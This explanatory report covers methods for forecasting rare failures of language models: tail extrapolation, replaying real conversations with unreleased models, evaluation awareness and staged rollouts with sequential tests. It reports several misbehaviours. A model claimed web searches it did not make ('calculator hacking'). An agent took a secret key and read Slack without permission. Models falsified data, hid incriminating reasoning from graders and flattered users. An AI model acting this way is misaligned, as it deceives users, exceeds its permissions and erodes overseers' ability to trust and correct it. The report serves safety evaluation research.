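Forecasts are noisy because the ten highest scores in a random sample depend partly on luck. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that this noise follows the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, and that it usually makes forecasts too high. When deployment is 100 times larger than the test and the tail is perfectly straight, the average forecast equals the worst score expected from 4.6 times as many inputs as the system will receive. This gives the developer some margin on average, but an individual forecast can still be too low.

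Curvature means the true scores bend away from the line beyond the tested range. The forecast is too high if they rise more slowly than the line and too low if they rise faster.

The forecast error can be much larger when the test misses a whole kind of input. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 uses an unusual jailbreak that works half the time. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no such input, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test misses the jailbreak and the other inputs follow the line in the earlier example, the developer will forecast a worst-query risk of 0.02 when the true figure is 0.5. Fitting a better curve to the same scores wouldn't help, because common inputs may reveal nothing about how the model handles the rare kind.

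Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, using eleven open-weight models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecasts were worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

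These tests were harsher than those of Jones and colleagues because each forecast used only 44 prompts and the factors of 5 to 246 come from the least favorable deployment size for each model. A related analysis of the smallest Qwen3 model set deployment at ten times the size of the test. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, while those from 5,000 and 25,000 were too high. A larger test can therefore remove the underestimate, but a developer wouldn't know in advance how large it needs to be.

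### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the line fits it better. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, measure the error and adjust the model to reduce it.

A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. For example, if the forecast is too low, making the test inputs riskier would raise it to match the deployment scores. In one experiment without protection against this, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

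They tested it with a password game, in which the system prompt contains a secret word and an instruction never to reveal it. Most of the prompts were moderately clever attempts to get the word, and about 1 in 300 was an attack that a computer had optimized against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

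Training with the new method reduced the typical forecast error from a factor of about 57 to less than 2. Squared error, the measure that Schwarzer and Niekum report, fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 when the model was trained directly not to reveal the password. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the new method's advantage was a more accurate forecast of the remaining risk, not a further reduction in it.

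The advantage was smaller in a second test, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. When Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected the forecasts using errors from the training sets, the factors rose to 52 and 26, respectively.

A better forecast can be misleading. In their first attempt on the toxic prompts, forecast errors fell for all four model sizes they trained, but the models they examined had stopped giving usable replies and mostly wrote asterisks. Training had included a penalty for changing the model's ordinary behavior, but the penalty applied to the wrong part of the reply. A later version, designed to change the model as little as possible, improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. It reduced the squared error by a factor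 of 3.2, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

A model trained on a risk score may also learn to lower the score without becoming safer. The score in the password game covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a version of the model before and after training. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model leaked it in none.

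The largest model trained in the experiments had 8 billion parameters, and each language-model score covered a single token. The method also needs training sets as large as the simulated deployment. A developer that can score so many inputs once could look at the worst of them directly, so the method is most useful when the developer will need many later forecasts from small tests. It protects less well against kinds of input that were missing from training. The developer also has to repeat its other safety tests, since training produces a different model.

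### When to rely on a forecast

A forecast is a reasonable rough estimate, to within about a factor of ten, if it meets four conditions. First, the test inputs must be a random sample of the traffic the system will receive. Second, the sample must be large enough to include every kind of input likely to be among the most dangerous. Third, the highest scores must lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Fourth, deployment must be at most about a thousand times larger than the test, the longest range that Jones and colleagues tried. They expect the method to work for billions of inputs, because on that plot billions are only a little further along the line. But larger volumes also include rarer kinds of input, and nobody has tested the method that far.

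The most useful check is to forecast a score the developer can already observe. A developer that has scored 100,000 inputs can fit the line to a random 1,000, forecast the highest score among the other 99,000, and repeat this with many random splits. If most of the forecasts are too low, or they often miss by more than the developer can tolerate, it shouldn't use the line for larger volumes. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a kind of input that makes up 1 in 10 million would probably be missing from all 100,000, and then no split could reveal the problem.

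The developer should also refit the line to the top 5, top 20 and top 50 scores. If the tail is straight, the three forecasts should be similar. A steady rise or fall across them suggests that the tail curves. The sample should also be recent, because traffic and attacks change. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt.

A fitted tail can look good and still give a false limit. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (2015) gives an example with 200 artificial data points, in which a standard fitted tail produced an upper limit below the true probability. A more cautious method, which considers the worst tail consistent with the data instead of one chosen curve, gave a valid limit. However, limits from this method can be much higher than the true risk.

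A very low forecast calls for particular suspicion. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is correct. Suppose a forecast puts the chance of a catastrophic failure at 1 in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the test missed an important kind of input, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

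(0.95 × 1/1,000,000) + (0.05 × 1/100) ≈ 1 in 2,000

Almost all of this figure comes from the possibility that the forecast is wrong. Refining the line would barely change it, but checking for missing kinds of input could lower it considerably.

### Extrapolating or provoking failures

A developer can search for prompts that make the model fail, or alter the model until it does, instead of extrapolating from a trend. Jones and colleagues warn that this can overstate or understate the risk. A search may find failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them, and it may miss common ones because the developer tried the wrong kind of attack.

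Schwarzer and Niekum object to importance sampling mainly on safety grounds. The method works by causing many failures, and causing a severe failure may be dangerous even in a test. An agent that deletes files in an isolated copy of a computer does no harm, but an agent that escapes its test environment might. For such failures, a developer may prefer to measure how close the model comes to failing and extrapolate from that.

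Developers have reason to provoke failures because a forecast alone gives them nothing to examine or fix. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) distinguish estimating how often rare outputs occur from exploring what they are like, and argue that predicting and controlling them requires both. A developer who forecasts that the worst of 10 million inputs will fail half the time still doesn't know whether the cause is an unusual language, a long conversation or a particular jailbreak.

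A developer can sometimes provoke failures and still estimate how common they are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes RARETRAP, a method that does this using only prompts and replies, so it works on models whose parameters are secret. It uses a separate model to define a population of prompts, then searches for failures while tracking how likely each prompt is in that population. In tests on ten open-weight and two frontier models, RARETRAP estimated the chance of replies that consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt population.

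The two approaches can also correct each other. If a search finds a new kind of jailbreak, the developer can treat it as a separate stratum, since adding examples to the general test set would distort the fitted line. If the jailbreak appears in 1 of every 10,000 inputs, a deployment of 10 million will contain about 1,000 examples. The developer can score 100 examples, fit a line to the ten highest scores and forecast the worst of 1,000. This is a much shorter extrapolation than one from a general sample that contains no examples of the jailbreak.

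## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Before release, nobody has a random sample of the inputs a model will receive. The closest substitute is people's recent conversations with the previous model. OpenAI deletes the old model's last reply from each conversation, has the candidate model write a new one and counts the failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* introduced this method, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the method's forecasts with what happened after OpenAI released the models.

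### The procedure

The developer removes account details and other identifying information from recent conversations, then picks user messages from them at random and deletes everything after each chosen message. Suppose a user spent twelve messages discussing a divorce and then asked whether anyone would notice if they disappeared. The candidate model receives the whole exchange up to that question, including the old model's replies, and answers it in a simulated ChatGPT environment.

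An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. The developer adds any important ones to its list, writes a grading prompt for each kind of failure and freezes the prompts. The forecast is the share of replies that a grader flags. If it flags 60 replies in 200,000, the developer forecasts 30 failures per 100,000 turns.

After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. The developer then checks whether its list missed an important kind of failure, whether each failure rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close each forecast was.

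Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides their mistakes. If the graders miss half of all failures both times, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

### Forecasts for three releases

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four OpenAI reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They made forecasts for the last three models, covering 20 kinds of failure. Eleven of these were disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a search. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

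The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 turns means a forecast of about 7 or 15. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 turns.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
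| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured rates on a logarithmic scale. But some failures are a hundred times as common as others, so a method can get a high correlation just by telling common failures from rare ones.

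A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about which failures will increase. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's fixed tests of hard prompts, which cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Across the three releases, the real rate of one of these failures changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the hard-prompt tests did so in 7.

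On hard prompts seeking help with violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2, with unsafe replies rising from 2.1% to 2.9%. Replay predicted that the real rate would fall, and it fell by more than a third. Both methods predicted that sexual content would become less common in GPT-5.2, but it rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns.

Three of the hard-prompt tests' six wrong predictions were about extremism. None of the models failed any of those prompts, so the tests predicted no change each time, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without extremism, replay scores 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 out of 10, a much smaller difference. Still, developers can't use a test that every model passes to predict a change, and replay doesn't have this limitation.

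When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

### Assuming that nothing will change

A developer could also skip the replay and assume the new model will fail as often as the old one. Replay did not clearly beat this assumption for GPT-5.4. Its predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, replay would do at least this well by chance about two-thirds of the time.

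Replay came closer to the actual rate than the no-change assumption did for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that large changes matter most. However, the developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, and choosing those cases afterward guarantees that the no-change assumption looks bad on them.

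A few common failures largely determined the average score. Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, but it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. These two results almost cancelled out in the scoring, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether replay is better or worse than assuming no change.

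Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in early March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, more than a month after release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the results. However, OpenAI didn't have the new forecasts when it decided to release the model.

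After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found and corrected two errors. One had made the hard-prompt tests' estimates less accurate. The other was a copying mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse. Before the corrections, replay estimated rates better than the hard prompts did for 8 of 9 kinds of failure (p = 0.006). Afterward, it did better for 6 of 9 (p = 0.047), and they say this result shouldn't count as confirmation. Replay didn't significantly beat the no-change assumption in any version, including the one from March.

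OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes a pre-release forecast that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 failures per 100,000. OpenAI expected the failure rate in real use to be lower because other safeguards would stop some of these replies. A later simulation, intended to be more realistic, lowered the forecast to 36.5, but the measured rate was 63.4, so the change made this particular forecast less accurate.

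### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its browser tool to do arithmetic, which OpenAI's researchers call calculator hacking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the model then told users that it had searched the web. Users could therefore mistake a calculation for information from a web page.

OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward during training without doing what its developers intended. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT conversations during the period they studied, and the most common misaligned behavior in any of the releases.

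OpenAI didn't have a test for calculator hacking before it released GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.1 write new replies in old GPT-5 conversations and ran their automated audit on those replies. They concluded that the audit would have found the behavior before release. The GPT-5 conversations didn't need to contain calculator hacking, because GPT-5.1 produced it in its own replies.

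This result is encouraging, but it covers only one common behavior in a retrospective test. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, so it did not provide a second example. How well such an audit detects rarer failures depends on its sample size and on what the auditor recognizes.

Replay underestimated how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by more than 80%, when it actually tripled. If the developer had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the forecast would have been well below it before release, but the measured rate would have been 3.5 times the limit.

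Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, but they don't identify the exact cause. The behavior depends on the browser tool, so even a small difference in how the simulation presented that tool might have made the behavior less likely. A developer that knows a failure involves a particular tool should check the simulation of that tool before trusting a forecast that the failure will be rare.

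### Unrealistic simulations and changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people use the new model differently. After release, the developer can separate these causes by taking real conversations with the new model and replaying them with that same model. If the simulation were perfect, the replay would give about the same failure rate as real use.

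As an invented example, suppose the forecast was 10 failures per 100,000 turns and the real rate is 60. The developer replays the new conversations and gets 15. The change in traffic explains the difference between 10 and 15, a factor of 1.5, and the simulation explains the difference between 15 and 60, a factor of 4. The full error is the product of the two, a factor of 6. The two errors can also offset each other, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

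For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. They suspect the main problem, which they have since fixed, was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service.

The factor of 2.5 reflects differences in conversation history as well as changes in what people ask. Real conversations with GPT-5.4 contain its own earlier replies and users' reactions to them, while the replayed ones contain GPT-5.2's replies and users' reactions to those. The small error suggests that this difference had little effect for two similar models. It might matter more for a model with a very different personality, because users would respond to that model differently.

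A developer can check for simulation errors before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. When Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2, they got 37.6 harassing replies per 100,000 turns, compared with 56.0 in real use. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the ratio of these two rates would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, closer to the measured 63.4.

But this correction isn't reliable. For sexual content, the GPT-5.2 replay gave too many failures, so the same adjustment would have lowered the GPT-5.4 forecast from 92.1 to about 81, further from the measured rate of 110.2. A better response to a mismatch is to repair the simulation, or to compare replays of the two models with each other, which cancels out any error that affects both equally. Williams and colleagues used such a comparison to predict the direction of change.

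They also found that failure rates often varied more from week to week with one model than from one model to the next. System prompt updates during the same period may explain some of that variation. Even so, the variation is a good reason to replay the most recent conversations instead of averaging over several months.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are much harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests to other services. By the time the developer replays the task, the files may have changed and the services may respond differently. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

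OpenAI gives the agent's tool calls to another language model, which simulates the tools by writing what each would probably have returned. If the agent calls a tool to list the files in a folder, the simulator writes a list. The simulator has only the conversation to work from, so it has to invent much of the output, and the agent may detect inconsistencies in it.

Williams and colleagues gave the simulator four kinds of help:

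- The record of the original task let it reuse the real result whenever the new agent made the same call.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time let it run some commands for real in an isolated environment.
- A database of past tool calls showed it what such results usually look like.
- Read-only access to network services let it look up information without changing anything.

The simulator could also use the original record to reproduce ordinary malfunctions, such as a service that stops responding. An agent is often more likely to misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly, so a simulation in which every tool worked could make the agent look safer than it is.

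The test of the simulator used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A language model, acting as judge, compared a real ending and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

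The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might have detected more. A simulation can also be realistic on average and still give the wrong rate of rare failures. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself was a more direct check, and it gave rates of misaligned behavior close to those in the original tasks.

OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor checked for serious misalignment, defined as behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra, a 53% reduction.

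If the tasks are independent, the counts are small enough that the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Despite the overall improvement, the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. In one task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

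These results concern OpenAI employees using a coding agent. OpenAI cautions that the results are a better guide to risk inside the company than to the behavior of agents used by the public.

### Evaluation awareness

Because replayed conversations are real, they contain fewer signs of a test than artificial prompts do, which should reduce evaluation awareness.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones and 99% to 100% of ordinary tests. The ordinary tests included coding problems, mathematics competitions and scenarios designed to elicit deception. They often had obvious features, such as exam-style questions, that made them recognizable as tests. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mislabeled as tests were mostly from users trying out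 the model or getting help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested during the task. The researchers therefore also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was being tested for alignment. They found such statements in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of the deception tests.

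The comparison favors replay partly because so many of the ordinary tests were artificial. OpenAI's hard-prompt sets, like replay, come from real conversations, and OpenAI acknowledges that such tests don't have the same problem. Replay's advantage over those sets is its representative sample.

Newer agents also seem more likely to recognize a replay as a test. In the coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. Several models had produced the original tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how Astra reasons. In a direct comparison of endings, which OpenAI considers more informative, the judge mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time. That is fairly close to guessing, but further from it than the 49.5% in the earlier study.

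A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in the internal activity of six open-weight models. They measured how each model's activity differed between 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair suggesting a real user and the other an evaluator, and used that difference to separate benchmark questions from real conversations. At each model's best layer, this method ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

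Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to 1,000 test prompts showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal signal barely predicted which replies would show it. The benchmark questions differed from the real conversations in topic and style, which might explain part of the separation. Still, a developer can't treat a chain of thought that doesn't mention testing as proof that the model doesn't recognize the test.

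### Whether awareness changes behavior

The evidence from 2026 on whether evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Heidari and colleagues cite both *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* and *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*. They also describe a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues altered a model's internal activity and made it behave more as it would in deployment. This is stronger evidence of an effect than a model's statements about tests, because the researchers changed the suspected cause.

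In the replays of coding tasks, stated awareness of being tested doesn't seem to explain why Astra did better than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% across all tasks. But this doesn't exclude tasks in which a model recognized the test without mentioning it.

Awareness could also make a model look worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects that were not part of the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

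Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If it attacked only because it had correctly identified the targets as fake, the test overstates the danger. But models from other developers have attacked real systems after mistaking them for simulations, so this reasoning isn't a dependable safeguard.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. Apollo concluded that low rates like this were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short time it had for testing. That seems right, because a developer can't correct the failure rate by subtracting the aware cases without knowing how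 the model would have behaved if it had believed the task was real.

### Failures that replay can miss

In the ChatGPT study, the candidate model wrote only one reply to each conversation. Replay can therefore show how the model responds to a user who is already in crisis, but not whether it would have made the crisis worse over the previous 30 messages. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several replies in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. Simulating several replies may still help with a constraint that weakens gradually over a conversation, even if it doesn't improve forecasts of average failure rates.

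The sample was also limited to users who allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models, and it excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and products other companies had built on OpenAI's models. If people are more likely to use Temporary Chats to discuss private matters, such as suicidal thoughts, the forecasts could be least representative for some of the most serious constraints.

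Outside researchers can't use private conversations at all, although Williams and colleagues got weaker but still useful forecasts from WildChat's public ones.

Rare failures may not appear in any affordable sample. OpenAI says that its experiments couldn't measure behavior less common than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Forecasts can also be imprecise well above that limit. If the self-harm forecast for GPT-5.4 came from 200,000 replies, its rate of 5.5 per 100,000 represents only about 11 failures. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 10 per 100,000, so the sample couldn't have shown whether GPT-5.4 was better or worse than GPT-5.2. The developer could replay more of the risky conversations and reweight the results, as in stratified sampling, but Williams and colleagues leave that for future work.

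Some graders also depend on the model's chain of thought. For example, they count a fabricated fact as deception only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was false. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If later models continue this trend, the measured rate of deception could fall without the models becoming more honest. Because the developer uses the same graders after release, the forecast would still appear accurate.

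Replaying old conversations can miss failures that a new feature makes possible. If the previous model couldn't send emails, its conversations contain no requests to send one. Replay can also miss failures in models that work alone for long periods, since their persistence gives them more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of such a model revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.

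## Releasing in stages and deciding when to stop

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and it finished the rollout the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several checks the update had passed. Fixed test sets covered subjects such as math, coding and personality, and safety tests covered misuse and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use.

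OpenAI's update generally did well on the test sets, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some staff testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The company gave more weight to the users' ratings than to the testers' unease and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

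A larger A/B test would probably only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so sycophancy can raise a model's ratings. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in training, so the test measured something the model had been trained to increase. To detect the problem, someone would have needed to grade replies from both versions for sycophancy.

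### What each stage can reveal

The rollout took about a day, and OpenAI needed two more days to recognize the problem. In a staged release, the developer gives the new model to successively larger groups and waits long enough between stages to examine the results.

The first group to get the model is usually the developer's own employees. The developer can monitor them closely and withdraw the model at once, and employees know enough to report odd behavior. But few of them are teenagers or use the model in Swahili, and many use it mainly for coding.

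The next stage is testing with users who opt in. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to add an "alpha" phase before some launches for users who wanted to give direct feedback. Volunteers can explain what bothered them, which is more informative than a thumbs-down, but they aren't a random sample. Suppose 1% of ordinary users have very long conversations about their personal problems, but only 0.1% of volunteers do. A group of 10,000 volunteers would then include 10 such people on average, compared with 100 in a random sample of the same size.

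Releasing a new version to a small random share of users, which software engineers call a canary test, gives the developer its first representative estimate of the failure rate. The developer should keep each user on one version, because switching between models would obscure how either one behaves with that user's memories and habits. On a service with 10 million turns a day, a 1% share provides 100,000. If a day passes without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 failures per 100,000 turns.

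Releasing the model to a larger share of users can reveal rarer failures and problems in smaller groups. If 1% of turns are in Uzbek, a release to 1% of users produces about 1,000 Uzbek turns a day, and a release to 10% produces about 10,000. The developer should keep a comparison group on the old model throughout, since Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more from week to week than between models.

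Some harms, such as emotional dependence on the chatbot, may take weeks to develop. To measure them, a developer can keep a small random group on the old model for months after the general release.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose the old model fails once per 100,000 turns and the candidate fails twice. The number of turns needed in each group to tell them apart is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

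Here, p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group therefore needs about 2.4 million turns. The comparison takes 24 days if each group has 1% of the service's users, and less than three days if each has 10%.

The groups can differ in size. If everyone outside the 1% share serves as the comparison group, the old model's failure rate is known almost exactly, and the candidate needs only about 1.2 million turns, or 12 days.

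Smaller differences require far more data. Distinguishing a rate of 1.2 failures per 100,000 turns from a rate of 1 per 100,000 takes about 43 million turns in each group. Clustering also increases the number of turns needed. With the design effect of 2.9 from the earlier example, the 2.4 million turns become about 7 million.

### A fixed stopping rule

A developer can also compare the candidate's failure rate with a fixed limit. Suppose the developer tolerates 1 failure per 100,000 turns and plans a stage of 1 million turns. A model that fails at exactly the tolerated rate will average 10 failures per stage, but by chance it will have more than 10 about 42% of the time. Stopping at the 11th failure would therefore cause too many false alarms.

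If the developer stops at 18 failures instead, a model at the tolerated rate triggers a false alarm about 1.4% of the time, and a model with twice that rate triggers the alarm about 70% of the time. Stopping at 16 raises the false alarm rate to 4.9% and the detection rate for the doubled failure rate to 84%. These figures assume that the grader finds every failure and that failures occur independently.

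The developer can watch the count during the stage and stop as soon as it reaches 18 without raising the chance of a false alarm. The count never falls, so if it reaches 18 early, it would also be at least 18 at the end. But each new count adds another chance of a false alarm. If the developer starts a new count every week and applies the same rule to each week's million turns, it has about a 53% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the failure rate never changes.

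Lowering the threshold for early checks causes the same problem. Suppose the developer checks the running total after every 100,000 turns and sets each threshold so that the check, taken alone, has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The threshold is 4 failures at the first check and 16 at the tenth. Over all ten checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 11%.

With enough checks of an ordinary p-value, a false alarm becomes certain, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. In *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, Lindon and Malek (2020) ran 10,000 simulations with no real difference to detect. An ordinary test checked repeatedly raised 654 false alarms, compared with the roughly 500 that a single check at the 5% level should produce. A test designed for repeated checks raised 37.

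### Tests that allow constant checking

Tests of this kind, called sequential tests, work like a bet against the claim that the model is safe enough. The bettor starts with $1. Each failure doubles the money, and each safe turn costs the bettor about 0.001% of it. After n turns with k failures, the bettor has

E = 2ᵏ × e^(−n/100,000)

If the true failure rate is at most 1 per 100,000 turns, the bettor can't expect to make a profit. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the money ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. So the developer can check after every turn, for as long as it likes, and raise the alarm at $20 with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Statisticians call E an e-value. The table compares the number of failures that would trigger this alarm with the number for an ordinary test run only once.

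| Turns so far | Failures expected at the tolerated rate | Alarm if checking only once | Alarm if checking constantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 500,000 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 million | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| 2 million | 20 | 29 | 34 |

The sequential test is most useful when a model is much worse than expected. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, the test raises the alarm after about 56,000 turns on average, or 13 hours at a 1% share. A rule of stopping at 18 failures would take about 180,000 turns. If the rate has only doubled, the sequential test takes about 850,000 turns on average, and it may be somewhat less likely than the 18-failure rule to detect the problem within the first million turns.

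The developer also needs a rule for moving to the next stage. If the bettor's money falls to 5 cents, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2 per 100,000. Reaching that point takes 300,000 turns if there are no failures, or about 980,000 turns on average if the model's true failure rate is 1 per 100,000. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) has a similar rule for canary tests, which lets developers stop a test once any remaining difference is too small to matter.

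Lindon and Malek's test compares two versions using only their failures. If the groups are the same size and the versions are equally safe, the next failure is equally likely to come from either group. If the candidate fails twice as often, two-thirds of the failures come from it. These proportions stay the same even if a busy weekend raises the failure rate in both groups. At a streaming company, the test took less than a second to detect a bug affecting about 60% of devices. Rare safety failures take much longer to detect because there are so few of them.

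A related method, the confidence sequence, gives a range for the failure rate and updates it after every turn. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance that all of its ranges contain the true rate. The developer can stop when the whole range is above or below the limit. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version with this margin of error on each side of the observed rate:

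√[ln(2 × log₂(2n) / 0.05) / (2n)]

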